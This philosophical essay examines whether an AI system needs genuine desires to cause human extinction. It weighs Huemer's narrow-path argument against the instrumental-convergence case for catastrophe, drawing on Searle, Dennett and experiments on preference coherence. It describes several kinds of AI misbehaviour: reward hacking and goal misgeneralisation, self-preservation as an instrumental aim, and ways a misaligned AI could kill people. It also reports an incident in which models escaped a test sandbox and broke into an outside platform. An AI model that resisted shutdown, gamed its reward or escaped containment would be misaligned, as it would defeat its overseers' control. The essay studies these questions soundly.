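# Whether AI Must Have Genuine Desires to Cause Human Extinction

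## Extinction scenarios, trained networks and the question about desire

Some AI researchers think a system far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Whether such a system would have to want anything to do so is disputed. The answer depends partly on what a desire is and partly on how trained machines behave in situations their makers did not foresee.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the best-known people to predict human extinction from AI, explains the danger by saying that a superintelligent AI (one that greatly surpasses people at almost every intellectual task) could use the atoms in human bodies for something else. The philosopher Michael Huemer quotes this remark in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, a post on his blog, Fake Nous. He replies that the usual extinction stories assume an AI that literally has desires, "in the same sense that we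 do". He thinks it is hard to find a plausible story without desires, because killing everyone requires a long and exact series of actions that a machine would almost never perform by accident.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a related complaint in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fortnow writes that a computer follows simple instructions and that reasoning about it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

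In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They do not claim that the AI must have feelings, and it may or may not have human-style desires. Their disagreement with Huemer is therefore mostly about whether an AI that steers without desire could ever bring about an outcome as specific as extinction.

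### Training a neural network

The systems in question are neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, combines them with a large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result into an output, such as the next word of a reply. Huemer imagines a person doing this calculation by hand with a book of 175 billion numbers. The work would take about a million years, and the person would still understand neither the question nor the answer. Huemer concludes that there is no reason to think the computer understands them either, though he admits he does not know what causes consciousness.

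Engineers start with random weights and choose a loss function, a formula that gives bad outputs a high number and good outputs a low one. In the first stage of training a language model, the training data are an enormous body of text, and the loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the average loss and η is a small step size. After many of these adjustments the network predicts text well, although nobody has set its weights by hand or written down how it makes its predictions.

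*The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The engineers understand the principle but may still be unable to explain what it produced.

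Developers usually go on to train the network by reinforcement learning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe how the system attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and an algorithm modifies the system to do the task better. For a chatbot, the score may reflect the judgement of human raters. The word "reward" can mislead, because it refers to a number that guides the adjustment of the network's weights and does not imply that the network enjoys the reward or even aims at it.

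### From a model to an agent

A trained model only maps inputs to outputs. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, and returns the results to the model as its next input. Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT access to the internet, was an early example.

Philosophers tend to require more than a feedback loop. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines "agentic planning" as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The planner has some representation of which actions lead to which outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criterion. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets the definition. Thermostats and forest fires do not, and neither does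 a language model that writes an excellent business plan merely because someone asked for one, since it does not choose its words to advance an objective of its own. On Carlsmith's account, a system can have any internal mechanism, provided it does something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

### The standard argument

Authors differ over the details, but most versions of the argument for extinction go through five steps.

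1. Great capability. Developers build AI systems that outdo the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Unintended goals. At least one of these systems ends up pursuing something its designers did not intend.
3. Instrumental convergence. Whatever the goal is, the system will probably do better at it by staying in operation and gaining resources.
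4. Conflict with humans. People need the same resources, and they can switch the system off or build a rival to it.
5. Human defeat. The more capable party wins, and everyone dies.

The first and last steps concern ability, and neither requires the words "goal" or "want". Those words first appear in the step about unintended goals, and the next two steps depend on them.

Two examples illustrate how a system might acquire an unintended goal. Bales and colleagues describe a program that engineers rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely, instead of winning the race. In another experiment, a program learned to gather apples, as well as shields to defend itself against monsters. When placed where there were no monsters, it kept gathering shields. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system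 remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. "Pursues" here describes what the programs did, and neither case is evidence that they felt drawn to points or shields.

The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. One such aim is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies some way in the future can act to achieve it then only if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for such aims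 because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them helps with many other things.

The instrumental convergence thesis has limits. An agent whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. An agent could also find resources useful without killing anyone. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger points out that the argument for extinction requires a "catastrophic" form of convergence, in which a wide variety of ends call for strategies that kill all humans.

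MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish as a model for the conflict. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. MIRI describes three ways in which a powerful AI with the wrong goals could kill people, also without hatred. It could take the air, water, food and other matter they live on; it could remove them as possible competitors; or, without seeing them as a threat, it could build machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable. To show who would win, MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than normal. Huemer doubts that intelligence matters that much. He argues that the world chess champion would beat the best program if the program had to play without one of its knights, and that people will begin with advantages at least that large.

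These authors reach conclusions of very different strength. Vold and Harris (2021) set out the argument in numbered premises in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. Carlsmith first estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. MIRI's research leaders would put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene soon.

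The middle steps matter so much because an accident is easier to stop than an opponent. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. He thinks an AI that did not seek power might do great harm but would not resist when people tried to stop it, and he finds it hard to see why they would fail to contain the damage in time. Like Huemer, he doubts that a malfunction alone would cause human extinction. The two disagree about whether a machine must have desires before it can work against the people trying to stop it.

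### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Much of the literature is imprecise about the outcome it predicts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found both critics and proponents using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. In the philosophical literature, existential risk usually includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

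*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes finer distinctions. In extinction, all human life ends. In near-extinction, the population shrinks drastically over thousands of years. Humanity might also survive but lose its autonomy, the ability to make meaningful choices about its own future. Or it might lose only political control to AI systems, while people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper reserves "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more.

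Vold and Harris report that the world's nuclear arsenals could cause an unprecedented number of deaths, but that experts assign a fairly low probability to extinction from nuclear war. The explosions would be unlikely to reach everyone, so extinction would probably have to come later, through uninhabitable land and a shortage of essential resources.

Huemer's argument is about extinction in the strict sense, and he grants that AI without desires can kill. He gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck and killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. He also finds it plausible that a computer error could start a war if armies put weapons under AI control, but he denies that such errors would together kill everyone. Carlsmith's argument concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which some or all people might survive, so an objection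 to the claim about extinction may not refute his conclusion.

### Consciousness, desire and steering

Three questions about an AI system are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is conscious, meaning that being that system feels like something. The second is whether it has genuine desires, meaning real mental states of wanting and not just behaviour that looks like wanting. The third is whether it steers, meaning that it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A system that steers can be said to want the outcome in the behaviourist sense, whatever goes on inside it.

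Steering comes in degrees, and the lowest are plainly mindless. Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Road to Wanting* begins with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater indefinitely, because it cannot predict, search through alternatives or learn. The second example is a digger wasp observed by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it. Each time, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and she started the routine again, about forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight inside. We can say that this wasp found a way around the obstacle without taking any view on what she felt.

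Philosophers disagree about whether a desire requires feeling or only the right kind of role in producing action, so deciding whether an AI is conscious does not automatically settle whether it has desires. Huemer's argument against machine minds is mainly about understanding, but he takes it to show that humanlike text is poor evidence of any mental state, including desire. By contrast, in a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues report that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals "quite literally" and credits current language models with beliefs, desires and intentions.

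As its defenders present it, the standard argument requires only that an AI steer the world toward particular outcomes. Bales and colleagues state that it does not assume that AI systems will become conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. MIRI likewise defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. A few paragraphs later, though, MIRI writes that an AI will "want" to prevent people from interfering with its work. Fortnow complains of a similar shift in Yudkowsky and Soares, who he says begin by treating desires as a way of speaking and then "go all in".

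Describing an AI in terms of desire does no harm as long as the argument also works in plainer wording. "The AI wants to avoid being shut down" can become "the AI selects actions by their effect on some outcome, and being shut down would make that outcome less likely", and the inference still holds. The inference would fail if any step tacitly assumed something more, such as resentment or an ambition that carried over from one task to the next, and only then would Fortnow's complaint have force.

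### Two readings of the question

People who ask whether AI must have genuine desires to cause human extinction sometimes want reassurance that AI systems without desires would be safe. But the absence of desires would rule out extinction only if extinction required them. Someone who shares all of Huemer's doubts about machine minds can still be as worried as Yudkowsky if they think that an AI's ability to steer toward outcomes is enough to cause extinction.

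If the danger of extinction does not depend on desires, the debate about whether AI systems really want things has no direct bearing on whether they could kill everyone, and attention should move to what they steer towards and how well they do it. If the danger does depend on desires, the debate becomes urgent, because anyone who takes talk of AI goals literally will think that AI systems already have the desires the danger requires.

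Huemer's argument supports the "must" in the question only as a claim about probability. He does not deny that a machine without desires could kill everyone through a freakish run of errors. He claims that extinction without desires is unlikely, so an objection has to show that it is reasonably likely, not just conceivable. He also does not think that desires would be enough to cause extinction. Humans are vastly more intelligent than ants, he observes, but have not tried to exterminate them, and people who learned how to build genuine desires would probably build benevolent ones. He still welcomes research on AI safety, because even a small chance of extinction is worth some effort to avoid.

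## What counts as a genuine desire, and whether AI systems have any

Huemer's argument concerns desires like ours, but he does not define desire, and philosophers do not agree on a definition. Some hold that only a conscious being can want anything. Others identify a desire by how it produces action, or by how well it explains behaviour. Some writers who start from biology think that only things that evolved have real goals. Whether a machine has desires can therefore depend on which account one accepts.

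Five cases help to tell the accounts apart: a thermostat, a heat-seeking missile that turns when its target turns, a chess engine, a company trying to take over a market, and a language model playing a villain who longs to end the world.

### Desire as a conscious state

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters and writes back the shapes the rules prescribe. His replies could convince a Chinese speaker that he knows the language, yet he understands neither the messages nor his replies. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is not the same as understanding them, so a computer, which only handles symbols by rule, understands nothing. Huemer updates the story for neural networks, which contain weights rather than rules about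 Chinese, by giving the man a book of 175 billion numbers.

Searle applied the argument to extinction in a 2014 essay for The New York Review of Books. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the main passages in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* Searle finds it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill everyone. But he thinks it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us on their own, because they have no beliefs, desires or motivations. He grants that an unconscious computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess. But he argues that anyone who fears a malicious superintelligence fears real malice, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

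On this account, thermostats, missiles and chess engines have no desires. Strictly speaking, companies have none either, although their managers do. A language model can write any number of speeches for a villain without caring whether the world ends.

Critics of the Chinese Room often point out that individual brain cells do not understand Chinese either. Huemer replies on Fake Nous that a computer is not doing what a brain does. People do not learn English by reading eight million web pages, and they have observed the things that words refer to. A brain also consists of 86 billion cells sending electrical impulses to one another, whereas the "neurons" of an artificial network are generally not physical objects. These differences are real, but Huemer does not say which of them a desire depends on. The difference in observation has already narrowed. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT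 Have a Mind?* describes Google's PaLM-E, which joins a language model to a robot arm. When someone asks it for the bag of crisps on the counter, it can find the bag among other objects and pick it up.

Fortnow starts from computer science instead of consciousness. On the blog Computational Complexity, he describes a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols by following a fixed list of simple instructions. He accepts that such a machine can be impossible to understand. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. But he warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it wants something. He thinks that if an AI seems to pursue goals, that is a property of its training.

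One of Fortnow's readers asks whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If so, Fortnow needs to explain what it is. Otherwise, computation can produce agents that at the very least strongly appear to have desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about biology. He described a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). People would have no desires if being made of mindless parts ruled out having them.

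The reply shows that we can't conclude a computer wants nothing just because it only follows simple instructions. It does not show that any computer has desires, and Searle can consistently hold that brains do something besides compute. Fortnow is also right that complexity alone is not evidence of desire. His remark about training is weaker, because evolution and upbringing gave people their desires, and nobody concludes from this that those desires are unreal.

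### Desire as a cause of action

According to the Humean theory, the most widely accepted theory of action, an agent needs both beliefs and desires to act. Desires set the agent's goals, and beliefs guide how it pursues them. More accurate beliefs make those goals easier to reach, but beliefs alone do not give an agent a goal.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophy paper about whether a game-playing program could turn into a general agent, defines desire in this tradition: an agent desires P if it is disposed to take whatever actions it thinks will probably bring P about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, a person desires P if she is inclined to do things that would make P happen, provided that her beliefs were true. She believes P if she is inclined to do things that would get her what she wants, provided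 that P and the rest of her beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the fridge. If the fridge is empty, she gets no milk, but she would have got it had her belief been true. Neither definition of desire mentions feeling, so a machine can have desires in this sense without being conscious.

Many things have desires under this definition, but most of the desires it gives to machines are very narrow. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a thermostat's only desire is to send a signal when its thermometer reading passes a threshold. It doesn't want the room to be comfortable, because it will turn on the air conditioning in a cool room if the sun shines directly on the thermometer. A heat-seeking missile will chase a flare, which suggests that it wants heat rather than aircraft. AlphaZero, a program that plays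 chess better than any human, wants to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, not to win chess matches. If it wanted to win matches and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

Representationalists, including Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a desire requires more than a disposition. They hold that a desire for P requires an internal state that represents P and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Language models seem to have internal states that represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second and simpler network, to work out the board position from the activity inside the first. The probe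 classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

However, a model of the board is more like a belief than a desire. A network could represent the world in great detail without having any internal state that directs its actions towards a particular outcome. So Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but only inconclusive evidence that they want anything.

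### Desire as the best explanation of behaviour

Dennett proposed that we can predict many systems by taking the "intentional stance". We assume that the system has certain beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. List quotes a definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the general view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They note that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that the view does not require consciousness.

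Interpretationism can easily attribute desires to too many things, since almost anything behaves as though it wanted to do what it does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the worry that even a thermometer might qualify. Dennett answers that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermostat fails this test because a wiring diagram explains everything it does. A chess engine passes because, although nobody can follow its calculations, a player who assumes that it is trying to win will correctly expect it to take an undefended queen. Companies pass too, since an economist explains a price cut by what the firm hopes to gain. The missile is harder to classify, because its engineers can explain its path by its guidance system, but a pilot trying to evade it will do better to think of it as a pursuer. List reports that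 many people find Dennett's view too dependent on the observer for this sort of reason. List prefers to ask whether there are good explanatory grounds for treating a system as an agent.

Even philosophers who accept this approach disagree about whether language models have desires. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist or narrowly dispositional theory. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They grant that it is natural to describe a coding agent as wanting to satisfy the user's request, since it divides the task into parts, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when the tests fail. But they note that its goals come from the user and that each session begins with no memory of the last. Their most serious concern is that a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour,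 which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

The worry that an AI system's goals come from someone else is not very persuasive, since a soldier who is given an order can still want badly to carry it out. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two answers to the worry about instability. Each session might create a separate agent with its own desires, so that an agent playing chess in one session has no interest in the poem another agent wrote in an earlier one. Or all the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, with the model sometimes saying what it does not believe. An observer can explain almost any inconsistency afterwards by thinking up a hidden goal, so the second answer needs a goal that also predicts what the model will do next.

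A model playing a villain is a good test of interpretationism. While it only writes speeches, the best explanation is that somebody asked for a story and the model is supplying one. If it could also send emails and run programs, and it began to take the steps the villain would take, storytelling would explain less and less of what it did.

### Desire as an evolved drive

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that much of the fear of AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". In his view, evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to preserve itself, while digital systems have targets that are "myopic, narrow, circumscribed" and depend on context. If nobody asks a language model anything, he writes, it will sit idle forever.

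Boudry gives deception as an example. A moth with misleading markings on its wings intends nothing, but its genes have a kind of interest in fooling predators, because genes that do so leave more copies. A language model that produces a false statement has no comparable stake, since its future reproduction does not depend on whether anyone believes the statement. Boudry therefore thinks that such models show only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes love shows only the appearance of love. He accepts that the appearance can be worrying, and that natural selection in the wild might eventually give AI systems real drives. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

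None of the five cases has an evolved drive of its own, though the company employs people who do. But the account relies too heavily on history. If an animal identical to a fox formed by chance last night, it would still go after the hens, even though it would have no evolved drive, because it would have no ancestors and its genes would have no record of success.

Boudry's statements about how AI systems behave are easier to test than his account of interests. One of his readers points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boudry could correctly answer that the models had no evolutionary stake in the break-in, but lacking one didn't stop them.

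### The five cases compared

| Case | Conscious state (Searle) | Disposition to act | Best explanation (Dennett) | Evolved drive (Boudry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, to send a signal at a set reading | No | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | No | Yes, to follow heat | Borderline | No |
| Chess engine | No | Yes, to reach a winning position | Yes | No |
| Company | Only in its staff | Yes | Yes | Only in its staff |
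| Language model playing a villain | No | Unclear while it only writes | Perhaps, within one session | No |

Representationalists would be stricter than the second column, and would probably deny that a thermostat has any desire. The accounts disagree most about the chess engine, but Searle and Dennett's disagreement over whether it has desires would give them no reason to expect different moves from it.

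### Whether a narrow system could acquire broader desires

Even if a chess engine has a desire, that desire threatens nobody. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that such a system could never develop more dangerous desires by itself. The argument depends on what the paper calls productive desires, which can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. Combined with the belief that there is lettuce nearby, it produces a new desire to eat the lettuce. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to advance a particular pawn, but it cannot produce desires about anything outside chess.

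The next step in the argument is that observation can correct beliefs but not desires. Someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking does not show them whether to want rain. A new desire must therefore come from a desire the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer. Since a narrow desire produces only desires at least as narrow, a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent, however intelligent it becomes. The paper uses this argument against Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a system that nobody designed as an agent.

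Animals may look like a counterexample, as their general desires arose from much simpler beginnings. The paper replies that natural selection was an outside influence and took billions of years. Another objection is that a machine acting in the physical world, such as a robot lawnmower, might learn that sticks get in its way and come to want to remove the tree that drops them. The paper answers that real robots have much more specific instructions than their behaviour suggests. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, for example, changes direction at random when it bumps into something, without wanting a clean floor.

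If the premises are right, there is no reason to fear that a chess program will start wanting power. They are much less reassuring about the systems in the standard argument for extinction, because training is itself an outside influence, and developers now deliberately train systems to carry out almost any task a user describes. A desire can also have a narrow goal without limiting the means of reaching it. An agent that wanted to win one particular game of chess, and would do anything to win it, might bribe its opponent or cut off the power to a rival program. The paper concedes that if a machine wanted to make as many paper clips as possible and came to believe that people would try to stop it, it could form a new desire to eliminate the threat.

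### Whether language models have stable preferences

If desires are dispositions, or whatever best explains behaviour, experiments can help to show whether language models have them. A model whose preference between two outcomes reverses when the question is rearranged is a poor candidate for having desires. These experiments would not settle the question for Searle, who thinks that no behaviour can.

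The best-known evidence for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the one that came first. They then tried to summarise each model's choices with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers. Because models do not always answer the same way, each outcome x received an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

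P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better-liked outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

The summary fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate fell below 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from activity inside the networks. A representationalist would look for this kind of evidence, but it is incomplete because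 a probe can detect information that the network does not use when it chooses.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that fitting numbers to a fixed set of choices is too easy. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the earlier study and built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Win rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48 for successive versions would violate this rule because the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

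Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the sequences obeyed it. The lowest score was 10.1 per cent, from a model that had been through only the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could identify the better rung, since they chose the higher of two rungs 97.3 per cent of the time in direct comparisons. Larger models did not reliably score higher, as GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, in one case from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7.

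The test counts a single small dip as a failure, even if the other steps all go up, but it passes a model that never changes its answer. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, so some of its high score may come from indifference to the improvements. A less strict test found that, on about 95 per cent of ladders, a statement's position helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models' preferences therefore tend to follow the order of the ladder, but not consistently at every step.

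Changing the setting has a similar effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The models' broad rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. This casts doubt on the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which may hold in one setting and not in others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, likewise reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models but finds that no single fixed set of numbers describes their values accurately.

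*Framing Matters* (2026) surveys experiments in which AI systems gave different answers to questions with the same meaning but different wording, including moral dilemmas. But people are also sensitive to framing, and few deny that people have desires. Perfect coherence would be too high a standard for attributing desires to machines if most people would fail it.

A harder problem is that most of these experiments record what models say they would choose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that Gu and colleagues found substantial differences between the preferences models stated and those their decisions revealed. A model might rank hypothetical outcomes consistently but do nothing to bring any of them about, while another might rank them inconsistently but work for hours to make software pass its tests. For the risk of extinction, consistency in what a model works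 toward matters much more than consistency in its answers.

### What difference a desire would make

Searle admits that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, and Häggström uses this admission against him. A z-desire ("z" is for zombie) is whatever in the duplicate produces the behaviour that a desire produces in the person, but without any consciousness. If the person can come to desire the end of humanity, the duplicate can come to z-desire it, and will then act in the same way.

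Häggström also gives the example of chess programs, which does not require copying a brain. These programs adjust how they evaluate positions by playing many games against themselves. A program may come to value having both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to, and it will then tend to move them there. Calling this a z-desire rather than a desire makes no difference to the game. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers making a similar point, that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

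An account of desire is therefore relevant to extinction only if it implies that a machine without desires would act differently from a machine with them. An account that implies only that the machine's wanting is not real may still matter for how people ought to treat the machine, but it doesn't help them judge whether they are safe from it. Boudry does predict a difference in behavior when he claims that AI systems will wait for instructions and will not try to preserve themselves, and people can check these claims by watching what the systems do.

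Huemer claims that a machine without desires would almost certainly fail to perform the actions that kill everyone. His argument therefore depends on how such a machine would behave, whereas Searle's depends on whether its malice would be real. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, Huemer's claim is plausible, but the Chinese Room gives no reason to think that machines lack desires. If a desire is a conscious state, the Chinese Room may give such a reason, but Huemer would also have to show that an unconscious machine could not do what a conscious one does. The thought experiment cannot help him show this, because the man in the room sends out the same answers as someone who knows Chinese.

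## The narrow-path argument, step by step

Huemer makes his argument in two short paragraphs of his post on Fake Nous. He gives it twice, first in terms of the actions a machine might perform and then in terms of the weights inside a neural network. He does not number his steps, but the first version has four premises.

1. Killing everyone requires a complicated plan, with counter-measures against whatever people do to survive.
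2. Such plans are a tiny share of all the sequences of actions the machine could perform.
3. Without desires, a machine could end up following such a plan only because of a programming error or an unfamiliar input.
4. Errors and unfamiliar inputs do not favour lethal sequences over others.

If all four are true, a machine without desires is very unlikely to cause extinction.

The first premise rests on how people would react. Those who saw others dying in large numbers would flee, hide, look for a cure or attack the cause, and a plan to kill everyone would have to deal with all of this. The second premise is Huemer's picture of "an extremely specific, narrow path" through a huge space of possible actions. The third comes from his remark that it is hard to see how a computer would just happen to do exactly the right things because of an error or an unusual input, the only two causes he mentions.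 He leaves the fourth unstated, but he needs it because if some common error reliably led to a lethal sequence, extinction would be likely however few of the possible sequences were lethal.

### A worked example

Suppose that killing everyone takes 40 steps and that the machine has 20 options at each. The numbers are invented, and a real machine would have far more options, but they make the arithmetic easy. There are 20⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁵². Suppose that 10³⁰ of them, a million trillion trillion, end in extinction. A machine that chose each step by rolling a twenty-sided die would hit on one of these with a probability of about

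10³⁰ / 10⁵² = 10⁻²².

Repeated attempts would hardly help. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N × 10⁻²², which for a trillion attempts is one in ten billion.

The path in this example is not especially narrow at any one step. If the lethal sequences are those that avoid a fatal mistake at every step, 10³⁰ of them corresponds to between five and six acceptable options out of 20 each time. The random chooser has about a 28 per cent chance of getting through any given step, but fails because it has to do so 40 times in a row. If 18 of the 20 options were acceptable at each step, it would complete the sequence about 1.5 per cent of the time. Huemer's argument therefore requires both that extinction takes many steps and that most of the options at many of those steps ruin the plan.

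People's reactions support his argument. If people could respond to each of 40 steps in either of two ways, there would be 2⁴⁰ possible series of responses, about a trillion, and an action that worked after one response might fail after another. To succeed reliably, the machine would need a rule for what to do in each situation. A machine that chose at random would ignore the situation, so the more people could do to save themselves, the fewer of its sequences of actions would be lethal.

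Real machines do not malfunction by choosing actions at random. The random chooser is a simple model of the fault in the fourth premise, which is no more likely to produce a lethal sequence than any other sequence of the same length. Huemer's example of a fault is even simpler, since the self-driving Uber car just failed to brake and did not chase the pedestrian it killed.

### The version about weights

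Huemer then gives a different argument, about neural networks, though he introduces it with "In other words", as if he were restating the first. Training settles on a set of weights that makes the loss low, and he thinks this set is highly unlikely to be one of the tiny number that would lead the network to cause human extinction.

In the first version, the machine normally behaves well, and Huemer asks how likely a fault is to send it down a lethal path on a particular occasion. The second version is about which machine the engineers end up with. A network with lethal weights would be doing exactly the calculation its weights specify when it killed people, not malfunctioning, and it might follow the lethal path whenever it had the opportunity. The figure of 10⁻²² does not apply to such a network, because the network does not choose at random. We would need to know how likely training was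 to produce it.

Repetition affects the two versions differently. A thousand unrelated faults in a thousand machines are roughly like a thousand separate draws from the space of sequences, whereas a thousand copies of one network all come from a single draw from the space of weights. If one copy would follow a lethal path in a certain situation, the others probably would too. Using more copies doesn't make it more likely that training produced lethal weights, but it gives such weights more opportunities to do harm.

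The two versions also cover different accidents. The second covers accidents caused by the network's response to an unfamiliar input, because the weights determine that response. It does not cover a mistake in the program that turns the network's outputs into actions, and such a mistake could do damage even if the weights were harmless. Whether a set of weights is lethal also depends on what the network can control. The same network might be harmless in a chat window but dangerous if it ran a laboratory.

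### When a small share means a small probability

In both versions, Huemer infers that the lethal cases are improbable because they make up a small share of the possibilities. That inference is safe only if nothing makes the lethal cases disproportionately likely. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which you should treat possibilities as equally probable if you have no reason to favour one over another.

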